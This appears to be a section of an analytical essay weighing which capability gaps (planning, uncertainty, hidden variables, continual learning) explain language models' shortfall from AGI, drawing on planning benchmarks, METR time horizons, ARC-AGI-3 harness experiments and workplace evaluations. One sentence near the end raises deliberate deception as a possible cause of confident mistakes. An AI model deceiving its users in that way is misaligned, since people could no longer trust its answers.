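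| Paint a floor pattern (Floortile) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Carry passengers in a lift (Miconic) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Collect samples with rovers (Rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Push boxes into place (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Fetch spanners and tighten nuts (Spanner) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Deliver packages (Transport) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The 11-problem lead could easily be luck. The classical planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three for each type of problem would have solved 253. So Gemini was about as good as a top planning program on this set. But even if Gemini had narrowly lost, its result would have refuted the claim that language models can't plan at all.

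Progress had been quick. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The random names lowered most models' scores more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero.

In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the problem types despite their random names (the blocks, the floor pattern, the boxes and the packages), so it might have remembered something useful about them. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems across those four types, and also seven fewer across the four it never recognised. Memory of the problem type doesn't seem to explain how well it did without the familiar words.

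More writing probably explains some of it. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a much larger effect of renaming on block problems that needed no more than 12 steps. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as more of the terms describing the blocks were replaced. The model tested never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. Its output was capped at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

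### What the results leave open

The results of Corrêa and colleagues refute the claim that models can only retrieve plans they have seen, but they don't show that the models search. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. Many sensible people would do the same, since this always works and needs almost no foresight, although the plan may be longer than necessary.

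Pushing boxes is a better test of foresight. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so one bad push into a corner can make the problem unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 box-pushing problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini did slightly better than Scorpion Maidu at painting floors, where the robots can also trap themselves, so it doesn't always do worse on problems that need foresight.

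Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They say classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, which is harder. They add that the models used far more energy and computing time, and that a model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid until a separate program has checked it.

The problems were also unusually tidy, because the files listed every action and all of its effects, and nothing happened by chance. The doctor with three possible diagnoses has no such file, so she has to predict what each test would show under each diagnosis, and some treatments work only some of the time. A good score on these problems shows that a language model can find a plan when someone else supplies a perfect world model.

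Researchers had already argued about how to interpret planning failures when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in 2025. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Critics replied that a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves (2ⁿ − 1 for n discs), too many for the models to list within their output limits. They also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

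The critics were right about those cases, but their replies don't explain why models failed solvable river crossings that took only 11 moves. Long plans are less of an obstacle now, at least when the steps are repetitive. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift problems.

### Before the model writes anything

A model that writes out a plan may or may not also plan inside the network. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the network represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the words leading up to it. When they altered that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier words to fit.

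*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit. Being able to predict the future word from the activations isn't enough. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, we can easily predict that 12 is coming, but the model may not have planned it.

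Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an", which the model can only determine by working out the answer first. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. It had internal components that represented "accountant", and it did worse when the researchers switched them off. Making such components five times as strong helped models that had got the answer wrong.

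The poetry results were less impressive. The largest Qwen model completed rhyming couplets correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the model's representation of the rhyme, the line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. The model usually wrote most of the line without much preparation, then retrieved the right sound from earlier text near the end. A few components did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

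Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, a reason why ordinary training produces so little planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, its next prediction still follows the correct "an" from the text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own bad choice, so training may reward looking ahead more. The experiments show that networks can pick a word in advance and prepare for it, but they don't show a network comparing several ways to reach it.

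Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead a network can work in a single pass. Their task is like finding a route from a railway station with several lines, all with the same number of stops. The model gets a list of which stops are neighbours and the name of one terminus, and must name the first stop on the line that leads there. Every line looks the same from the station, so the model has to trace the route back from the terminus. Longer lines therefore require more steps. In the main tests, the model could not write out its reasoning.

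A small eight-layer network learned to solve three-step problems. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps, although they are thousands of times larger. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted a model as reaching a given number of steps if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one of the line counts tested.

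The limit depends on how the models learn. Models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems with up to eight. Xu and colleagues think a model has trouble discovering a long procedure when it gets no credit until the whole procedure works. In earlier research, small networks trained on a mixture of short and long problems managed at least 15 steps in one pass. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the route, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

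Kambhampati is therefore right that fixed computation limits what a model can do between one token and the next, but his argument doesn't apply to a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. People let current models write as much as they need, so the limit makes little difference for most purposes. It would matter if someone asked for an instant answer, or if an agent chose each action without reasoning about it first.

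### Work that takes people hours

Real projects don't come with a list of actions and preconditions. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures longer work by the time a human expert would need to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than the expert. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

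To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Those two figures make β about 0.81, which implies that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

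A 50% horizon is an average over very different tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is 5.3 to 66 hours. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons were the same for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. Models have improved a lot since then, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

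The test contained too few long tasks. METR (2026) reports that 31 of its 228 tasks took at least eight hours, and that it had timed people on only five of those. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

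METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress was uneven. Models kept getting better at coding and other work that a program can check, but when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

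The same contrast appears in METR's tests of individual models. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, though, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

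Choosing a bad measure of success is a different fault from failing to look ahead. LeCun describes planning as finding the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The search for those actions may work well even when the cost is wrong, in which case the model will competently pursue an unhelpful goal.

Finishing a long task doesn't necessarily show foresight either. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent can do a lot of this by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. Lookahead matters more when a mistake is permanent, like pushing a box into a corner or sending the wrong email to a customer. A long time horizon on software tasks, where the agent can usually undo a change, is weaker evidence about those situations.

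### Ten thousand agents

The largest known search by language models produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work. The result shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof.

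Numbers help most when something can reliably recognise success. If each attempt independently has probability p of working, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one in 10,000 independent attempts is over 99.99%. On average, about ten of those proofs will be correct and 9,990 will be wrong. Without a proof checker, someone would have to find the correct ones.

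Checking intermediate results helps even more. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 10% of the time. Only one in 10²⁰ complete attempts would succeed, so even 10,000 agents would almost certainly fail. If a checker can confirm each step before the agents move on, they need about ten tries per step, or 200 in total. Real proofs are harder, because someone has to choose the steps, and a true intermediate result may lead nowhere.

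Choosing the general method is therefore an important part of the plan, and people disagree about where this one came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the top level of the plan and the agents worked out the rest, which would still be a great deal of mathematics.

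METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 different people could each do one. Likewise, a century of combined effort doesn't mean that any one agent followed a plan for a century. But the parts of a proof have to fit together, so the system as a whole must have kept track of how they were related.

### Whose plan is it?

A model that reasons in writing still seems to be doing its own planning, just as a traveller who works out a route with pen and paper has still planned the trip. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, the models had no tools, so the network itself generated every option it considered and rejected the ones it dropped.

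What the model writes may not accurately record how it reached the plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that writing more tokens before the answer improves the results, but they object to reading those tokens as a chain of thought. When a model writes "aha", the only certain difference on the next pass is one extra word in its context. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a way to test this. Researchers train small models to solve mazes, using the recorded steps of a standard search program, and can then check each step a model writes. Kambhampati and colleagues say such checks have found flaws in the logic of the steps.

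This is a good reason not to treat a page of plausible reasoning as proof of a search. It doesn't make the resulting plans less valid, since the validation program didn't check the reasoning. A model could also do useful computation with tokens whose ordinary meaning is misleading.

A model may have done some of the searching during training, before anyone gave it the problem. Developers have the model attempt many problems, use a program to check the answers, and adjust the weights in favour of the attempts that worked. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as moving the test into the generator, and mention a saying, attributed to Marvin Minsky, that defines intelligence this way. A model trained like this may produce a good plan on its first try because it no longer needs to explore the bad ones. People also become quicker at familiar kinds of planning, and we don't usually say that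 they can no longer plan.

When a language model works with other software, it is harder to determine how much of the planning the model did. In LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati's own proposal, a language model suggests plans, and outside programs check them and send back criticisms. Valmeekam and colleagues report that, before reasoning models existed, this arrangement solved 82% of a subset of the PlanBench block problems. The model generated the plans but relied on the programs to identify which ones would work.

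If a harness only returns error messages, the model still has to decide what to try next, so it seems fair to call the plan its own. If the model instead translates a delivery problem into formal language and runs a classical planner, the planner does the searching, though the translation may be the harder part when the request is a rambling customer email. Both systems can plan under a performance definition of AGI, but the one that calls the planner doesn't meet a definition that requires the network to do the searching.

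The difference matters in practice because a harness can check only some things. A proof checker can confirm a step in a proof, and a test suite can run a piece of code. No program can check in advance whether the doctor should order the scan before the blood test. For decisions like that, a system has to rely on the model's own predictions of what would happen and how likely each outcome is.

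## Which gap explains most of the shortfall

Latent variables, calibrated uncertainty and planning depend on one another, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from lacking each one. A problem small enough to solve exactly shows why.

### Two doors and a tiger

In a 1998 paper on planning under uncertainty, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra used a problem about a tiger. The variant below, which lets the agent walk away, is an illustration and doesn't come from their paper.

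An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and gets nothing for leaving. It can listen as often as it likes. Each time, it loses 1 point and has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side.

The best strategy is to listen until one side leads by three growls and then open the other door. Each growl multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a lead of three makes them about 182 to 1. Opening the door is then worth 9.4 on average. Reaching that lead takes about 4.2 listens, so the agent averages about 5.2 overall. It averages 4.0 if it stops at a lead of two and 4.2 if it waits for a lead of four.

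We can now remove one ability at a time. An agent that doesn't look ahead compares only immediate payoffs. Opening a door is worth −45 on average, listening −1 and leaving 0, so it leaves.

An agent with no variable for the tiger's position can't connect a growl on the left with what is behind the left door. Its odds for the two doors stay even however long it listens, so its best option is to leave.

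The last agent represents the tiger and looks ahead, but it treats its first guess as certain. It listens once and opens the other door, for an average of

−1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −7.5

| Agent | Tiger costs 100 | Tiger costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has all three abilities | 5.2 | 7.35 |
| Doesn't look ahead | 0 | 4.5 |
| Has no hidden variable | 0 | 4.5 |
| Treats its first guess as certain | −7.5 | 7.35 |

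When the penalty for meeting the tiger is only 1, even the best agent listens just once, so overconfidence does no harm. The other two impaired agents open a door at random. When the penalty is 50, all three impaired agents average zero. So which gap lowers the score most depends on the penalty.

The order of repairs also matters, so overconfidence has no fixed share of the shortfall even here, where we know everything about the agent. An agent that is both short-sighted and overconfident leaves and scores 0. If we give it only lookahead, its score drops to −7.5, because it now expects one growl to reveal where the tiger is. Fixing its overconfidence then adds 12.7 points. If we fix the overconfidence first, its score stays at 0 until it can look ahead.

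### Forty-three missing points

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Bengio and Marcus, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores real systems on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lost |
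|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 lost more points on long-term memory storage, such as recalling the name of someone it met yesterday, than on any other single ability. But visual processing, auditory processing, speed and working memory together make up 23 of the 43 missing points. The losses in working memory all came from tasks with sounds or images.

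The three alleged gaps account for much less. Planning is worth one point, which GPT-5 earned. The sample question is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities with limited flights. Avoiding hallucinations, the closest test of uncertainty, is worth four points, and GPT-5 earned none. Hidden variables are not scored separately. The nearest tests require the model to work out an unstated rule, and GPT-5 lost three of the five points on those.

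These numbers come largely from the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable, so the numbers don't show that uncertainty matters four times as much as planning. They also warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage, and its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so strengths can't make up for a zero. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 gets 67% for fluency and zero for avoiding hallucinations. The ordinary average is 33.5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.1%. The method isn't much help in ranking the gaps, though, because any zero brings the average close to zero.

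GPT-5 is also several generations old, and no one seems to have published scores for later models. The zero for hallucinations is probably out of date, because some newer models make up answers much less often.

### Is the main gap in learning?

Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, has ranked the remaining gaps by how hard they will be to close. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) distinguish gaps that need ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer. They expect ordinary engineering to solve the problems with vision, world models and hallucinations. They expect only continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, to need a breakthrough.

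Their case is strongest where a trend or an existing success supports it. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people average 88.9%. Claude models already hallucinated much less than GPT-5, which suggested that hallucination was a solvable problem, and later results have supported that.

The case is weaker for world models. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to fix this, but they had no trend to support that expectation. LeCun would say this is where a new design is needed.

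How hard a gap is to close is also separate from how many failures it causes. Continual learning could be the hardest gap to close even if other gaps cause most of today's failures, and a gap that causes many failures may be easy to close.

There is a good argument that the inability to keep learning after training causes many of language models' shortcomings. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it starts each new conversation without having learned anything from the last. Developers compensate by giving it notes, searchable records and a long context. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they don't scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

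*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the memory tests ban external tools, so a score of zero is unsurprising. As in the earlier dispute about the harness, zero is a fair score for the network alone but overstates the memory problem for a system that can keep notes.

Notes store facts better than they store skills that are hard to put into words. A hospital can keep a written list of drug allergies, but a radiologist learns to spot a faint shadow on a scan by seeing thousands of earlier scans, and nobody could write that skill down. It is an open question how many jobs depend on such skills, but in those that do, an AI system with excellent notes will remain a well-informed beginner.

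*Continual Learning*, an essay that calls this ability the missing piece of AGI, says we can't forecast when it will arrive. Researchers can extrapolate from rising language and mathematics scores, but not from a score that has always been zero. Khoja nevertheless gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to an essay written with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased this confidence.

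### How forgetting can look like a bad world model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the puzzles, read through 160 replays to find out why the models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common faults. The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one puzzle, Opus learned that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook puzzles for familiar games such as Tetris or Frogger. When they won a level by luck, they carried a false theory into the next one.

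Opus tended to commit to a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory but never settled on it. Both failures sound like the trouble that LeCun and Bengio predicted.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to the official test harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

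The tiger problem shows why this sort of forgetting is easy to misdiagnose. Suppose an agent has all three abilities but forgets each growl before it hears the next. Opening a door after a single growl scores −6.5 on average, so the sensible choice is to leave, which scores 0. The agents that lack lookahead or a hidden variable also leave and score 0, so an observer couldn't tell the three apart by their behavior.

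OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, later saw a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. Its paper, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, with one that preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
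|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, at different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

In the standard harness, Astra's score rose by 45 points between low and maximum effort, but the effort setting hardly mattered when its reasoning was preserved. This suggests that Astra was held back more by losing its earlier reasoning than by thinking too little. Memory doesn't explain everything, because the models themselves also got much better. In the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored under 1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

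Astra's notes are some of the best evidence that a language model can build a world model and plan with it. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Another listed which moving parts to lengthen or shorten, in order. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver, a model of moving patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

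Even so, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The puzzles have fixed rules and fixed goals, unlike most of life. The same action in the same situation also always has the same result, while the tiger's growls mislead the listener 15% of the time. Astra's score is therefore good evidence of how well it handles hidden rules and planning, but much weaker evidence of how well it calibrates its uncertainty. Astra also had to keep its reasoning only for the length of a game, so the score doesn't show whether it could learn a trade over a year.

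### Counting mugs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures on easy questions. It has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

The top five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter test.

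If mistakes were spread evenly, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. The best models seem to lack specific skills rather than make careless errors.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. That share is high partly because 58% of the questions included a picture, but the error rate on those questions was still about twice the rate on the others, or somewhat more. The designers had also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the mix of errors partly reflects that selection.

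Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text. This result is more informative than the count because it suggests that the models weren't failing the visual questions for lack of reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report a similar result for Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the patterns as text, although the logic was the same.

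We can't conclude from the exam that planning and uncertainty cause few errors, because it had no planning category and the quality checks removed every question on probabilistic reasoning.

There is also no human figure to compare with the 85.8%, because nobody tested the same person on all four variants four times each. Four people answered the original question in each family and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models on a single try. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four got right. Before the filtering, it was 80.3%.

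### Stopping at the first attempt

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on work its own employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

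In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, struggled to identify the key findings and relied on their first attempts. Any of the alleged gaps could explain this reliance on first attempts, which resembles the agent opening a door after hearing one growl. A model might stop because it can't search for alternatives, because it is too confident in its first answer, or because it never represented the task in a second way. It might also simply have learned in training that users like quick answers.

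Hong also found that the models preferred their own work to better work by people, which helps to separate these explanations. A model that can't tell which of two reports is better won't gain much from writing ten of them. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had a proof checker to pick out the successes, but no such program exists for a research plan. So at least part of the trouble seems to be poor judgement of quality. This would make a planner choose badly, as a wrong cost would in LeCun's design, though it isn't quite any of the three gaps.

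The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises the same difficulty about confident mistakes. They may come from a model's poor awareness of what it knows, from training that rewards confident claims, as Kalai and colleagues argue, or even from deliberate deception. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish between these causes.

An experiment that changes only one thing is much better evidence. Preserving Astra's reasoning came close to this, although it changed two settings at once. Turning a visual puzzle into text is another example. In both cases the score changed a lot while the weights stayed the same, so the weights' ability to reason can't have been the only limit.

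### One general factor

Perhaps the gaps are not worth separating, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests this idea with a method psychologists have used on people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, g, explained the pattern.

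Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer then found the weighted sum of the five scores that captured the most variation between models. It captured 90%, whereas the figure in people is typically 40–60%.

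That strong pattern needn't have a single cause. In a primary school, the children who read best also tend to run fastest, because they are older. Language models show a similar trend, since newer ones are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Krakauer therefore separates g as a statistical summary from g as a real mechanism, and finds mixed evidence for the mechanism.

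The "fall" in the title refers to a drop in how much of the variation on four tests the general factor explained, from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer thinks reasoning models have started to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish that, as the paper says.

The correlations that remain between tests after subtracting the general factor are also weaker evidence than they look. Krakauer found that most were negative, with an overall average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the general factor here is nearly a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting the average from five numbers leaves remainders that add up to zero, so when one is high the others tend to be low. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. More interestingly, hard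 mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Newer models also have slightly different strengths. On Epoch's general index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software tests alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A general index can also miss large differences. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

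The method can detect only differences between models, and this limitation matters more for the question of gaps. If every model scores zero for long-term memory storage, that ability adds no variation and drops out of the analysis, even if it is the biggest difference between models and people. None of the five tests measured calibration or long plans either. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with any ranking of the gaps between models and people.

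### Weighing the rival rankings

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning first among six problems, followed by continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Hierarchical planning means dividing a large goal into smaller ones and planning for each. According to the post, language models have made no progress on any of the six. This claim is hard to defend given the results of Corrêa and colleagues on planning, or Astra's on unfamiliar puzzles. The best remaining argument for putting planning first is that models still do poorly on open-ended projects, which require deciding which smaller goals are worth pursuing. But the recorded failures seem to reflect bad judgement at least as much as a lack of foresight.

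The argument for latent world models has also changed. Models do represent hidden variables, so the serious complaint is now that those representations are unstable. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) group memory, belief revision and latent states under "persistent state modeling". They say current systems reason mostly over the text they have written and don't keep stable internal commitments from one interaction to the next. The survey doesn't rank its five groups of gaps, but this grouping makes sense because an agent can't update its belief about where the tiger is if it loses that belief before the next growl. If Akinrele and colleagues are right, some of what critics call a missing latent variable is a memory problem.

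Data efficiency is another candidate. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, which was also LeCun's starting point. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency" crudely lumps together different abilities. Astra's results support that view. Its training used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet the trained model learned new puzzles from fewer actions than most people needed.

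Uncertainty, which Gary Smith called the biggest obstacle and Bengio treats as central, probably explains more of today's shortfall than either of the other two gaps. No study seems to have compared all three on the same test, so any ranking is an inference from separate experiments. The best models can plan well when given the rules, and they can work out hidden rules in orderly environments. They are much less dependable at detecting when a user's intent is unclear, asking the right question, or treating their first draft as possibly wrong. The tiger example suggests that such faults matter little in low-stakes, reversible work and a great deal when a mistake is permanent. Better training has already reduced one of them, confident guessing on factual questions, so the shortfall from uncertainty may not last.

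The lack of continual learning probably explains more of the shortfall than any of the three in jobs that last for months, because a person in such a job improves and a model with fixed weights mostly doesn't. The evidence for this is weaker than its supporters' confidence suggests. It rests largely on two old models scoring zero with their tools switched off, and on the plausible idea that some skills can't be captured in notes. A better test would give the same model a year of one company's work, once with good notes and once with weights that kept updating, and compare its performance at the end.
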